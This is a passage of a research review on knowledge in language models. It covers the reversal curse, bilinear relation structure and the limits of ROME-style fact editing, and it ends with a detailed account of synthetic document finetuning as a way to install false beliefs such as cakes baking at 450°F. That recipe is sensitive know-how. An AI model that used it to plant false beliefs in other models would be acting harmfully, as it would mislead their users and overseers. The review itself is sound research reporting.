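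Next-word models can get similar practice. In one method that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested, each training example contains a copy of the passage with blanks, followed by the complete passage, which the model learns to produce. To fill a blank at the start, the model has to use words that come later in the copy.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* compares two diffusion models with three next-word models, each finetuned on facts in one direction only and then tested in both. The table gives the percentage of exact matches. T-REx is a set of facts in triple form. The last two columns give reverse accuracy on parent-child pairs.

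| Model | Type | T-REx, forward | T-REx, reverse | Trained from parent to child, reverse | Trained from child to parent, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 92.3 | 81.5 | 48.3 | 43.7 |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 83.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next-word | 87.3 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Next-word | 89.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Next-word | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

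The difference is large on all three tests. The families are real, so a few of the reverse answers may come from earlier training. Dream's low score on T-REx may have to do with its developers starting from a next-word model.

According to the paper's theory, a diffusion model can reuse what it learned because the stored link between two words does not depend on their positions. The researchers tested this in a one-layer diffusion model by changing only how it represents position. On sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5 per cent with a scheme that mixes position into the stored content. It was 43.1 per cent with RoPE, which most current models use, and 99.8 per cent with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention by distance. A one-layer next-word model scored zero.

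Diffusion models still fail many reversals. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the diffusion model LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then taught it to answer "A's parent is whom?". It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0 per cent of the time. It scored 46.7 per cent on "Who is B's child?" and 24.9 per cent on "Whose parent is B?", even though the answer to both is A. It also scored only 24.5 per cent on "Whose child is A?", which runs in the trained direction, so much of the failure comes from wording.

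When given a company, LLaDA named its chief executive 83.7 per cent of the time, but when given the executive, it named the company less than 1 per cent of the time, which He and colleagues attribute to an imbalance in the data for such facts. In questions about families, the model repeated Manny De La Garza's name when asked for his child, and in another case it changed "Schermerhorn" to "Bhermerhorn".

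The remedy hides whole names at once, adds reversed versions of 200 facts and trains the model to name the converse relation. This raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" only from 46.7 to 49.8 per cent, and the company scores stayed below 3 per cent. The method also needs facts written as triples, and ordinary web text is not in that form.

### Whether a reversible fact is stored once or twice

A model that answers in both directions may have stored one fact that it can recall in either direction, or two separate facts. If the facts are separate, editing one would leave the other unchanged.

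Coda-Forno and colleagues, writing in April 2026, argue that a model stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries. They call the first entity in a training fact the source and the second the target. As the previous section described, reversal accuracy fell to zero when training never required the model to predict the source. They also ran the opposite test, in which a masked model saw the target in every example but never had to predict it. That model could not produce the target even in the forward direction.

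The successful models took the direction of the relation into account rather than just loosely associating the two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never answered "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than.

The evidence that a model stores a fact and its reverse as separate entries is the distance between its activations for the two at the point of answering. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured this distance on 20 facts. Their more detailed findings are less certain, because their distance measurements suggest that the next-word model trained with blanks groups facts by subject more strongly than the masked model does, while their classifier suggests the opposite.

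Kim and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025). They trained next-word models with 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. A typical training sentence is "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall", which means that Emily's husband is Curtis. For half of the families, the data covered eight relations, such as husband and sister. For the other half, the researchers left out every statement about who someone's father or mother was and tested the models on those statements, which a model could infer from the ones about sons, daughters and spouses.

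They trained 27 models, three at each of nine levels of weight decay. All of them learned the training facts perfectly. Every model with a weight decay below 1.0 did badly on the missing parents. At higher levels, some models were almost perfect while others still failed, depending on the random seed.

To find out what the successful models had learned, Kim and colleagues took each person's vector at the last token of the name and fitted a matrix M for each relation, so that the score

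sᵀMo

was close to 1 for true facts and close to 0 for false ones. Here s is the subject's vector and o the object's. The score is called bilinear because it is linear in each of the two vectors. It is also a single number, so transposing it changes nothing:

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs.

If the matrix M scores "the husband of s is o", then its transpose Mᵀ gives the same score to the pair in reverse order, as a matrix for "wife" should.

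For example, let Emily's vector be (1, 0) and Curtis's (0, 1), and let the matrix for "husband" have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). With Emily as subject and Curtis as object, the score is 1. With the two swapped, it is 0, the correct score for the false claim that Emily is Curtis's husband. The transposed matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). With Curtis as subject and Emily as object, it gives 1, the correct score for the claim that Emily is Curtis's wife.

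In a model that had passed the reversal test, the fitted matrices gave the right person at best more than 95 per cent of the time in families not used for fitting. Guessing among the plausible members of a family would be right one time in three. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave a good matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father". None of this worked in a model that had failed the test.

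Kim and colleagues then made 50 edits to each model, each giving one person a new husband. They finetuned the output matrix of a single feed-forward layer until the model had learned the new fact, and repeated this for each of the 12 layers. Nearly all the edits taught the model the new fact. In the models with the bilinear structure, the edits also changed the model's answers about who the new husband's wife was and who the children's father was, which almost never happened in the other models. Across models, the best accuracy of the fitted matrices was closely related to how far edits spread (R² = 0.939).

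That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models tended either to succeed or to fail, and two well-separated groups can produce a high R² even if the structure predicts little within each group. The researchers also didn't remove the structure from a working model to see whether edits stopped spreading. The best layers to edit were 1 to 4, while the structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. Their explanation is that an edit has to come before the structure has formed.

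The invented families are also much simpler than real knowledge. The members of a family all share a middle name and a surname, so the keys at the end of their names probably overlap far more than those of the Eiffel Tower and Rome. An edit to one person could therefore reach the others more easily. This can't be the whole explanation, because the unsuccessful models used the same names. The test also counts an edit as successful when it makes a woman's new husband the father of her existing children. That follows in a world where every father is married to the mother, but it would be an error in a real family. Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models contain such structures.

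### Whether the two findings conflict

The training results seem to conflict. Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained a next-word model from scratch on data that gave most facts in both directions, and it scored close to zero on the rest. But the two datasets differ in ways that could matter. In the first, each document contains one three-token fact surrounded by some random tokens. In the second, each document lists a whole family's facts, and the model sees every family in 1,000 different orders. A missing parent can often be inferred in more than one way, for instance from a fact about the son or from the other parent's marriage.

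The families also meet the condition that the source must be something the model has to predict. Emily is the answer to who Curtis's wife is, even where the data never name her as anyone's mother. Because the sentences are in random order, one that ends with a child's name is sometimes followed by one that begins with the parent's, so the model has to predict the parent's name soon after reading the child's, though without the word "mother". The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that accuracy falls to zero when the source is never predicted.

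The findings about internal structure are also compatible with a shared structure. In the example above, the matrix for "husband" turns Emily's vector into (0, 1), which matches Curtis, and turns Curtis's vector into (1, 0), which matches Emily. These two results are at right angles, although both come from one matrix. One would therefore expect activations to be far apart at the point of answering whether the model has two separate entries or a shared structure. The classifier that Coda-Forno and colleagues used doesn't settle the matter, because it tested for a characteristic difference between the activations for a fact and those for its reverse, which a bilinear relation need not produce.

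A more direct test is to edit the forward fact in a model that can answer both ways and see whether the reverse answer changes. It changed in the successful family models, but not in an October 2026 experiment on large diffusion models.

### Editing a diffusion model from both sides

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* edits LLaDA and Dream with Multi-View Edit, which turns one statement into two insertions. For the forward direction, it hides the new object and searches for a value at the subject's last token that makes the model restore the object. For the reverse direction, it writes the new object into the sentence, hides the subject and searches for a value at the new object that makes the model restore the subject. In the edit about England's capital, this would be a value at "England" that makes the model restore "Paris". The method then writes both key-value pairs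 into layer 7 with a rank-one update like ROME's.

The method also has to allow for differences in wording. Attention in a diffusion model runs both ways, and causal tracing showed that the first attention layer brings the relation's wording into the subject's position. The subject's key therefore changes with the wording. To handle this, Multi-View Edit makes several versions of the statement by hiding 40 or 70 per cent of the relation words or adding short phrases around the statement. It then averages the keys and searches for one value per direction that works for every version.

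The table shows the percentage of BAKE's reverse questions that the models answered as the edit requires.

| Edit | LLaDA, open | LLaDA, yes/no | Dream, open | Dream, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 18.2 |
| Forward only | 22.5 | 38.9 | 20.1 | 32.1 |
| Both directions, relation words visible | 42.0 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 44.1 |
| Both directions, relation words partly hidden | 63.2 | 55.6 | 83.6 | 55.8 |

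An open answer counts as correct here if the model assigns it a higher probability than the old answer. The scores can be compared between rows, but not directly with published scores for next-word models, which come from different models and sets of edits. A forward edit did not change the open reverse answers, even in models that read in both directions and often reverse facts learned in training. For edits, at least, these models behave as if they stored the two directions of a fact separately.

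The overlap between keys explains why. The paper calculates how much of an inserted vector a question receives, using the same formula that gives the reach of a ROME edit. In LLaDA, a reverse question received 8 per cent of the vector with only a forward key, 56 per cent after a reverse key was added, and 61 per cent after the extra versions of the statement were added too. Questions about neighbouring subjects in CounterFact received 3 per cent.

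The yes/no columns give further reason to doubt that form of question. Forward edits raised the yes/no scores by 8 and 14 points while the open answers stayed the same, perhaps because the question contains the edited subject's name. The unedited models also answered "yes" to 30.6 and 18.2 per cent of the questions. According to the paper, BAKE selects its edits using only the open questions, so it assumes, without measuring, that next-word models start at zero on yes/no questions. If those models also said "yes" to some of the questions before editing, their scores overstate the effect of the edits.

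Two-sided editing did not make the forward edit less reliable. On BAKE, forward prompts still succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time in LLaDA and 97.7 per cent in Dream. The models did much worse on free-form answers. The researchers took 2,272 questions that each model had answered wrongly, inserted the correct facts and asked the questions again in other words. LLaDA's answers were then at least partly right in 25.5 per cent of cases and Dream's in 39.3 per cent.

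Multi-View Edit also requires labels for the subject, relation and object of each statement. The benchmarks supply these, but an ordinary sentence from a user may not. The method also inserts only the converse of the stated fact. If an edit gave Prince a new sibling, the method would cover the question of whose sibling that person is, but the editor would have to add the sibling's profession separately if the model did not infer it.

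## Contradictions under paraphrase and indirect questions

One edit in CounterFact makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. A successfully edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". Someone who believed this would also say "English" if the question were reworded, asked in another language, or identified her by one of her films instead of her name. Whether an edited model does so depends largely on how closely the key that the question produces at the edited layer resembles k*, the key used in the edit.

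### Rephrased questions and free answers

A paraphrase that keeps the name usually produces a key close to k*. Words before the name can change the key, but words after it can't. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the subject's keys in GPT-J for 500 edit prompts and their rephrased versions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. In one group of ROME edits, the model answered 92.5 per cent of rephrased questions correctly after an edit to layer 5, and 31.7 per cent after an edit to layer 20.

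Edits also work less well in ordinary use than in standard tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called QAEdit from three standard question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers. When Llama-2-7b-chat wrote its own answers after editing, it got 38.5 per cent right, averaged over six editing methods. Scores under the usual test conditions are around 96 per cent.

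To explain the gap, they edited Llama 3 8B with 3,000 of the questions and changed the test conditions step by step. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are percentages.

| Test condition | Finetuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
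| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The usual test uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it predicts the next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test gives the model "Wilhelm Conrad" before it has to predict "Röntgen". The test also gives credit for partly correct answers and cuts off the output at the length of the correct one. Added instructions reduce GRACE's performance the most, probably because they move the activation too far from the key GRACE stored.

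For ROME, the largest drop comes from letting the model generate text until it stops on its own. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote Röntgen's name over and over. Another answer began correctly with "April 1st" and then became nonsense. Such answers are useless, but they don't show that the model reverted to the old fact, so the 38.5 per cent figure understates how often the edit affected the answer.

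Comparing original and paraphrased prompts under the same free-generation conditions shows the effect of wording more clearly. Yang and colleagues found that ROME edits to Llama 3 8B succeeded 87.7 per cent of the time on CounterFact's original prompts and 49.1 per cent of the time on paraphrases.

### Synonyms, translations and descriptions

Thibodeau used ROME to change a model's answer about where cheese comes from, replacing cow's milk with cow's poop. The model gave the new answer for "cheese" but the old one for the French word "fromage", presumably because the two words produce keys with little overlap.

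The edit did affect some words for particular cheeses, such as "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda". In one test, it made "milk" about 3,400 times less probable after "cheese" (a drop of 8.13 in log-probability). "Milk" also became less probable for these cheeses, but it remained more probable than "poop". With some other wordings of the edit, "poop" became the more probable word.

A claim about cheese can reasonably carry over to cheddar, but the reverse should not happen for all cheese. ROME's formula cannot make this distinction. The overlap that determines how much of an edit reaches another key has the numerator k*ᵀC⁻¹k, which stays the same when the two keys are swapped. Only the scale factor in the denominator changes. If an edit to "cheese" strongly affects "cheddar", an edit to "cheddar" will therefore tend to affect "cheese". In Thibodeau's test, an edit to "cheddar" lowered the log-probability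 of "milk" more for "cheese" than for "cheddar".

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, found a related pattern by comparing gradients. A gradient shows which weight changes would make an answer more probable. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the gradients for two facts:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)),

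where q is a question and a its answer. For a single feed-forward matrix and a single token, the gradient is gkᵀ, where k is the key and g is the gradient at the layer's output. The similarity of two such gradients is therefore

cos(g₁, g₂) · cos(k₁, k₂),

so it is near zero whenever the keys are unrelated. In the bilingual model Baichuan, the values for the same fact in English and Chinese were mostly near zero, and edits in one language rarely changed answers in the other. Across the related facts that they tested in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, the correlation between GradSim and the spread of an edit was as high as 0.85. The points formed two clusters, however, which can produce a high correlation on its own, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation.

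Edits fail more clearly when the prompt describes the subject than when it uses a synonym. When Thibodeau replaced Darrieux's name with a description based on one of her films, the model went back to giving French as her mother tongue. In another test, the edited model answered "French" every time the prompt contained "Jeff Bezos", but not when it contained "founder of Amazon". The last token of that description is "Amazon", so the early layers produce a key for the company. Later layers may identify the founder as Bezos, but that is too late to trigger the edit, which was made in an earlier layer.

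Edits carry over much more easily to another name for the subject than to a description of it. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found that edits worked for other names at least 86.8 per cent of the time in every combination of model and method they tested. A name like "Prince Roger Nelson" identifies the musician directly, so the early layers can probably produce a key similar to the one for "Prince".

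### Questions that need two steps

That result comes from RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues. It has 2,000 edits based on recent facts, 1,000 false ones about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false ones about popular subjects. For each edit, a program applied handwritten rules for 54 relations to facts in Wikidata to generate between 19 and 27 questions on average. The researchers scored a question only if the edit had worked and the unedited model already knew the other facts needed for the answer. For example, before asking about someone's new siblings, they checked that the model could name the new parent's children.

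After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 37.9 per cent of questions that add a step after the edited fact, such as the profession of Prince's new sibling. It correctly answered 37.7 per cent of questions that describe the subject instead of naming it, as with "founder of Amazon", and 26.5 per cent of questions about logical consequences, which include the converse of a symmetric relation like "sibling". ROME did worse on popular subjects. In GPT-J, its score on logical consequences was 53.8 per cent for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones, perhaps because models store more facts about popular subjects that would have to change.

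A wrong answer didn't usually mean the model had kept the old fact. Among 200 failures by LLaMA after ROME edits, 20.5 per cent gave the original answer, 45 per cent avoided answering with words like "unknown", and the rest were wrong in some other way. On average, LLaMA scored 29 points higher when the new fact was put in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" than after a ROME edit.

*SUIT* (2025) reports newer results for 100 edits to popular subjects. AlphaEdit scored 21.0 per cent on logical consequences and 48.2 per cent on questions that required a further step after the edited fact. On questions that described the subject, AlphaEdit, MEMIT and the paper's own method all scored zero. AlphaEdit's edits carried over to every alternative name, but MEMIT's did so only 13.1 per cent of the time, far below the original results. Success with alternative names therefore depends on the set-up.

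*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contains questions that require chains of two to four facts. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question asks where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered. The answer should change from Emeryville, where Pixar is based, to Beijing, because Watt worked for the University of Glasgow.

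The full set has 9,218 chains with invented changes and 1,868 with real ones, taken from differences between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata. Each chain's question is worded in three ways, and a model passes if it answers any one of them correctly. Zhong and colleagues used 3,000 of the invented chains in their main experiments. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of them correctly. After ROME edits, it could recall every separate fact in 84.6 per cent of the chains but answered only 7.4 per cent of the full questions correctly. After MEMIT edits, it answered 7.0 per cent of the full questions correctly.

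Letting the model write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 19.9 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent for the unedited model under the same conditions. This fits the account of keys. The question about *WALL-E* never names the University of Glasgow, so the key for that edit doesn't occur until the model writes the university's name in its reasoning. The edit can then take effect. MeLLo, a method from the same paper, also relies on explicit steps. It breaks the question into parts and checks each provisional answer against edits stored outside the model. It did much better than the weight edits.

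The order of the layers matters when a model has to answer without writing out the steps. Suppose an edit changes the Burj Khalifa's location to Spain, and a user asks which country contains the world's tallest building. The model has to identify the building as the Burj Khalifa before it can recall the location. If the edit is in an early layer, the model may not identify the building until a later layer, when it can no longer use the edit.

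He and colleagues tested this on two-step questions from MQuAKE. When the edit concerned the second step, as here, GPT-J scored 3.9 per cent with the edit in layer 5 and 10.0 per cent with it in layer 20. When the edit concerned the first step, for instance by changing which building is the tallest, the model scored 28.3 per cent with the edit in layer 5 and 3.3 per cent with it in layer 20. No single layer suits both kinds of question. Putting copies of the edit in six layers raised the average from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent but reduced locality on CounterFact from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent.

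Even an edit in a suitable layer can fail because the inserted answer is too strong. After an edit saying that the Eiffel Tower is the world's tallest building, a model asked which country the world's tallest building is in may answer "Eiffel Tower". With first-step edits in layer 5, this kind of error made 29.8 per cent of otherwise correct answers wrong, compared with 3.2 per cent in the unedited model. Qin and colleagues describe the same error after an edit saying that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, when the model also gives "Syria" as the language he speaks.

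MQuAKE and RippleEdits are older than most models now in use, but researchers still rely on them. In October 2026, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* listed both among the main tests of whether an edit spreads to related facts.

### Negated questions

A negated prompt such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" has the opposite problem. It contains her name, so the key is the same as in the edit, and the word "not" comes too late to change it. The edited layer therefore still inserts the vector for "English". Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues found very high gradient similarity between facts and their negations. Edits that raised the probability of the new answer more for the original prompt also tended to raise it more for the negated prompt.

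In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues also reversed the experiment by inserting negated statements, such as that Darrieux's mother language is not English. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama 3 8B produced the object from the edit ("English" in this example) after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits.

| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
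|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 86.8 |
| WikiCounterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 64.2 | 36.2 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 89.8 | 73.2 |

The last column is the most informative. CounterFact's new objects are false, so the negated statements, such as that Darrieux's mother language is not English, are true. But inserting them made the model give the false answer to the plain prompt 83.0 per cent of the time. The edit only optimises a vector to make "English" likely after the prompt, and tying the name to the word can achieve that, whatever the full statement means.

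The WikiCounterfact results don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods they tested collapse on all four datasets. After edits in the plain form, Llama 3 gave the new object for 4.2 to 8.2 per cent of the negated prompts, depending on the method, and Qwen2.5 did so for at most 14.8 per cent. The edits were also less successful on the original prompts in this dataset, so one possible explanation is that weaker edits let the rest of the sentence influence the answer more. Still, after edits that inserted the negated statements, Llama 3 answered at least a third of the plain prompts wrongly.

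### Whether the old answer survives

An edit can change a model's answer without removing the old one. In 46 per cent of the cases that He and colleagues examined, the original answer was still among the model's ten most probable next tokens. They suggest that ROME adds a stronger signal that competes with the old fact instead of erasing it.

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) showed that the right prompt can bring back the old answer. Its method, MEMENTO, learns an addition to the prompt and leaves the edited weights alone. Across three models and five editing techniques, the version that learns vectors instead of words recovered 80.07 per cent of facts that weren't used to learn the addition, so the addition can't simply contain the answers. It may change the subject's key enough to avoid the edit, or it may help models recall facts in general. The second explanation has some support,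 because a similar method improved factual recall in unedited models by 53.9 per cent relative to ordinary prompts.

Even ordinary training, which can change every weight, may leave the old answer in place. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) finetuned eight models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They used 25 facts in each of six subject areas, and each fact appeared in ten wordings. They tested whether a model could answer an open question (generation) and whether it could accept the right answer and reject a wrong one (verification).

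The models learned to verify facts before they could produce them. For part of the training, a model could judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure but couldn't name it when asked. Further training on unrelated facts damaged generation much more than verification.

In the next experiment, the researchers replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models soon produced the new answers and almost never the old ones. But when asked to verify an answer, they often accepted both the old and the new, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. None of the new training sentences stated that the old answer was wrong. Accepting both is a contradiction for facts that allow only one answer, such as which song held a given chart position in a given week, but not in their medical example, because a disease can have two cures.

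They looked for the same effect in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, which they could not retrain, by testing whether the models rejected false claims about which song held a position in the Billboard Hot 100 in a particular week. The models rejected a song less often if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. This is weaker evidence than the finetuning experiment, since models may simply confuse neighbouring weeks, but it suggests that newer and larger models also have trouble separating successive versions of a fact.

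Localised edits produce the reverse imbalance between generation and verification. As described earlier, a model edited with AlphaEdit usually produces the new object but judges the corresponding statement true much less often. The difference from finetuning probably comes from what each method trains. A localised edit searches for a vector that makes the model produce the new object, and the search does not involve judging statements. Finetuning on many wordings seems to teach recognition first, although the two studies used different models and facts.

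### When an edit has no single right consequence

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that the right answer after an edit is often unclear, although some of these tests assume it is clear. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. When new information conflicts with old beliefs, the agent has to give some of them up, and philosophers have no agreed rule for choosing which.

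One of their examples is an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. The edit doesn't determine whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street also doesn't establish where the prime minister lives now. An edit that makes a model believe the moon is made of cheese would affect so much of history and astronomy that nobody could list all the consequences.

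The Eiffel Tower edit has the same problem, because it doesn't specify whether somebody moved the tower to Rome or built it there. The tower could have opened in Paris in 1889 if engineers later moved it, but not if they built it in Rome. A model that still gives Paris as the opening place has not necessarily failed to absorb the edit. Thibodeau asked a similar question about whether the people associated with the tower might now belong in Rome too.

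A useful test is whether the edited fact logically implies the answer. A model edited to say that Darrieux's mother tongue is English contradicts itself if it judges the statement "Darrieux's mother tongue is English" false. The same test covers symmetric relations, alternative names and the claim that the Eiffel Tower is no longer in Paris. It is less clear whether French is still Darrieux's mother tongue, because people who grow up with two languages can have two mother tongues.

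Two-step questions usually fall in between, because their answers also depend on facts that the edit doesn't mention. If Rishi Sunak becomes prime minister, the prime minister's wife is whoever Sunak is married to, and it is reasonable to assume that the marriage hasn't changed. The chain about *WALL-E* requires a bigger assumption. If James Watt created a film from 2008, he probably wasn't an eighteenth-century engineer employed in Glasgow, and Pixar might be a better guess for his employer. The expected answer in the DiCaprio example is also doubtful. Qin and colleagues treat Arabic as the correct language after the edit, but a Syrian citizen who grew up in California would still speak English.

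Low scores on such questions overstate how often models contradict themselves, and when the edit leaves the answer open, a reply like "unknown" may be the best one. But this objection doesn't apply to the results on negation, true-or-false statements or symmetric relations, because there the edited fact settles the answer. It also doesn't apply when a model's answers mix several imagined worlds. A model could choose either history for the tower, but its answers would then have to fit that history.

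Hase and colleagues avoided the problem by building an artificial world in which the right answers can be calculated. They generated sentences about Wikidata entities whose properties depend on each other in known ways. For example, attending a school of architecture makes someone more likely to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences, edited it and compared its probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner given the same information. The probabilities consistently differed, so edits generalise badly even when the correct consequences are known.

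They also caution that the editing method may not cause every inconsistency. A model trained on text by many authors may simulate different authors in different contexts, in which case it may have no single set of beliefs to edit. It is also unclear whether training on fixed text teaches a model to revise beliefs, so a few more steps of similar training may not use any such ability.

An editor could respond to the problem of many possible worlds by describing the intended one more fully, for example by specifying that engineers took the Eiffel Tower apart in 1952 and rebuilt it beside the Tiber. That settles where it opened and who designed it, but not what now stands on its old site in Paris. Hase and colleagues list missing context as a separate problem, because a bare statement such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source, evidence or a surrounding conversation. A fuller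 description can't settle every question, but it only has to settle those that matter for the purpose of the edit.

A localised edit stores one object for one subject, so each further detail in such a description would need a separate edit. Finetuning on whole documents can include these details, and synthetic document finetuning starts from this kind of description, called a universe context.

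## Installing a false belief with synthetic documents

In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), one language model writes thousands of documents set in a world where a false claim is true, and another model trains on them as if they were ordinary web pages. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method from earlier safety experiments, and Slocum and colleagues refined it later that year. Both groups tested it on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C).

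### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The universe context for the cake claim is several paragraphs describing a world in which bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F. In Wang and colleagues' version, the bakers also put frozen butter in the batter. The context gives background, reasons the claim holds and some of its consequences. Slocum and colleagues also use universe contexts to settle side questions, such as whether the Earth's year would have a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

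A language model then breaks the context into key facts, such as the oven temperature and the state of the butter. For each key fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and turns each type into more specific ideas. For the cake claim, these might include a chapter on ovens for apprentice pastry cooks and a newspaper column about failed birthday cakes. The model writes several documents for each idea, then criticises and rewrites each one to make it more realistic and more consistent with the context.

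In a June 2025 correction, Wang and colleagues reported that this revision strengthened the belief only modestly. They had first reported a large effect, but because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision helped, but a second round made no difference or did slight harm.

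Slocum and colleagues normally use 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, for one universe context. Generating them costs about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

### Training with a masked prefix

Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag in front of every synthetic document. The model reads the tag, but the loss leaves it out. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

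L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the document's own tokens. Apart from the tag, this is the next-token loss of ordinary pretraining. They then add 40,000 ordinary web pages to the training data.

The tag and the web pages are meant to keep the model from bringing up hot ovens in unrelated conversations. The tag signals that a document about the claim is coming, so the model doesn't have to treat such documents as likely everywhere. But to predict their contents, it has to associate cakes with 450°F, and that association carries over to conversations without the tag.

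Training usually starts from a finished chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original matrices and learns a low-rank change to add to them. Slocum and colleagues normally use rank 64, but changes of rank one also installed beliefs when training made ten passes through the documents instead of one. A ROME edit also has rank one, so low rank alone can't explain why ROME's edits are shallow. LoRA, however, changes matrices throughout the model and fits them to thousands of documents instead of one sentence.

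### Why documents might work in both directions

A large and varied corpus should contain the claim in both orders. A recipe that starts with the name of a sponge cake and ends with "bake at 450°F" trains the model to produce the temperature after the cake. An oven manual that lists the uses of each setting might put 450°F first and cakes second. Finetuned models mostly answer questions correctly only when the questions follow the order of the training text, so having both orders should help with questions in both directions.

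The documents also state many of the false belief's consequences. After a localised edit, the model has to infer that hotter ovens would wear out sooner or need different safety rules. An SDF corpus can include documents about oven maintenance and kitchen safety in a world where cakes are baked at 450°F. If a trained model does well on indirect questions, this may be partly because its training documents covered similar topics.

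This explanation is an inference, because neither Wang and colleagues nor Slocum and colleagues tested reversal directly. The cake claim would be a poor test of reversal, because pizza and bread can also bake at 450°F.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* comes closer to a test with one false fact, that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. One question asks how high Canada's capital is above sea level. To answer in line with the false fact, a model has to get from "Canada's capital" to New York or the Himalayas. But the paper doesn't score such questions separately, and some training documents may directly discuss the altitude of Canada's capital. A proper test would train two models to believe that Paris is the capital of England, one on documents that always name Paris before England and the other on documents in both orders, and then ask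 each model for England's capital.

### Consistency, variety and quantity

To find out which features of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that sometimes contradicted the universe context, made the claim only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Having Claude rewrite them to be more consistent or more direct strengthened the belief substantially. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

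The apparent authority of the sources made no difference either. Models learned the claim equally well from documents that cited famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

Varied documents helped on only some tests. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Compared with models trained on varied documents, models trained on paraphrases did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones, such as estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Similarly, Wang and colleagues had found that a million tokens of paraphrases worked about as well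 as a million tokens of documents when models saw the true and false accounts side by side and were asked which was right. Paraphrases therefore seem to be enough to make a model assert the claim, while varied documents help it use the claim elsewhere.

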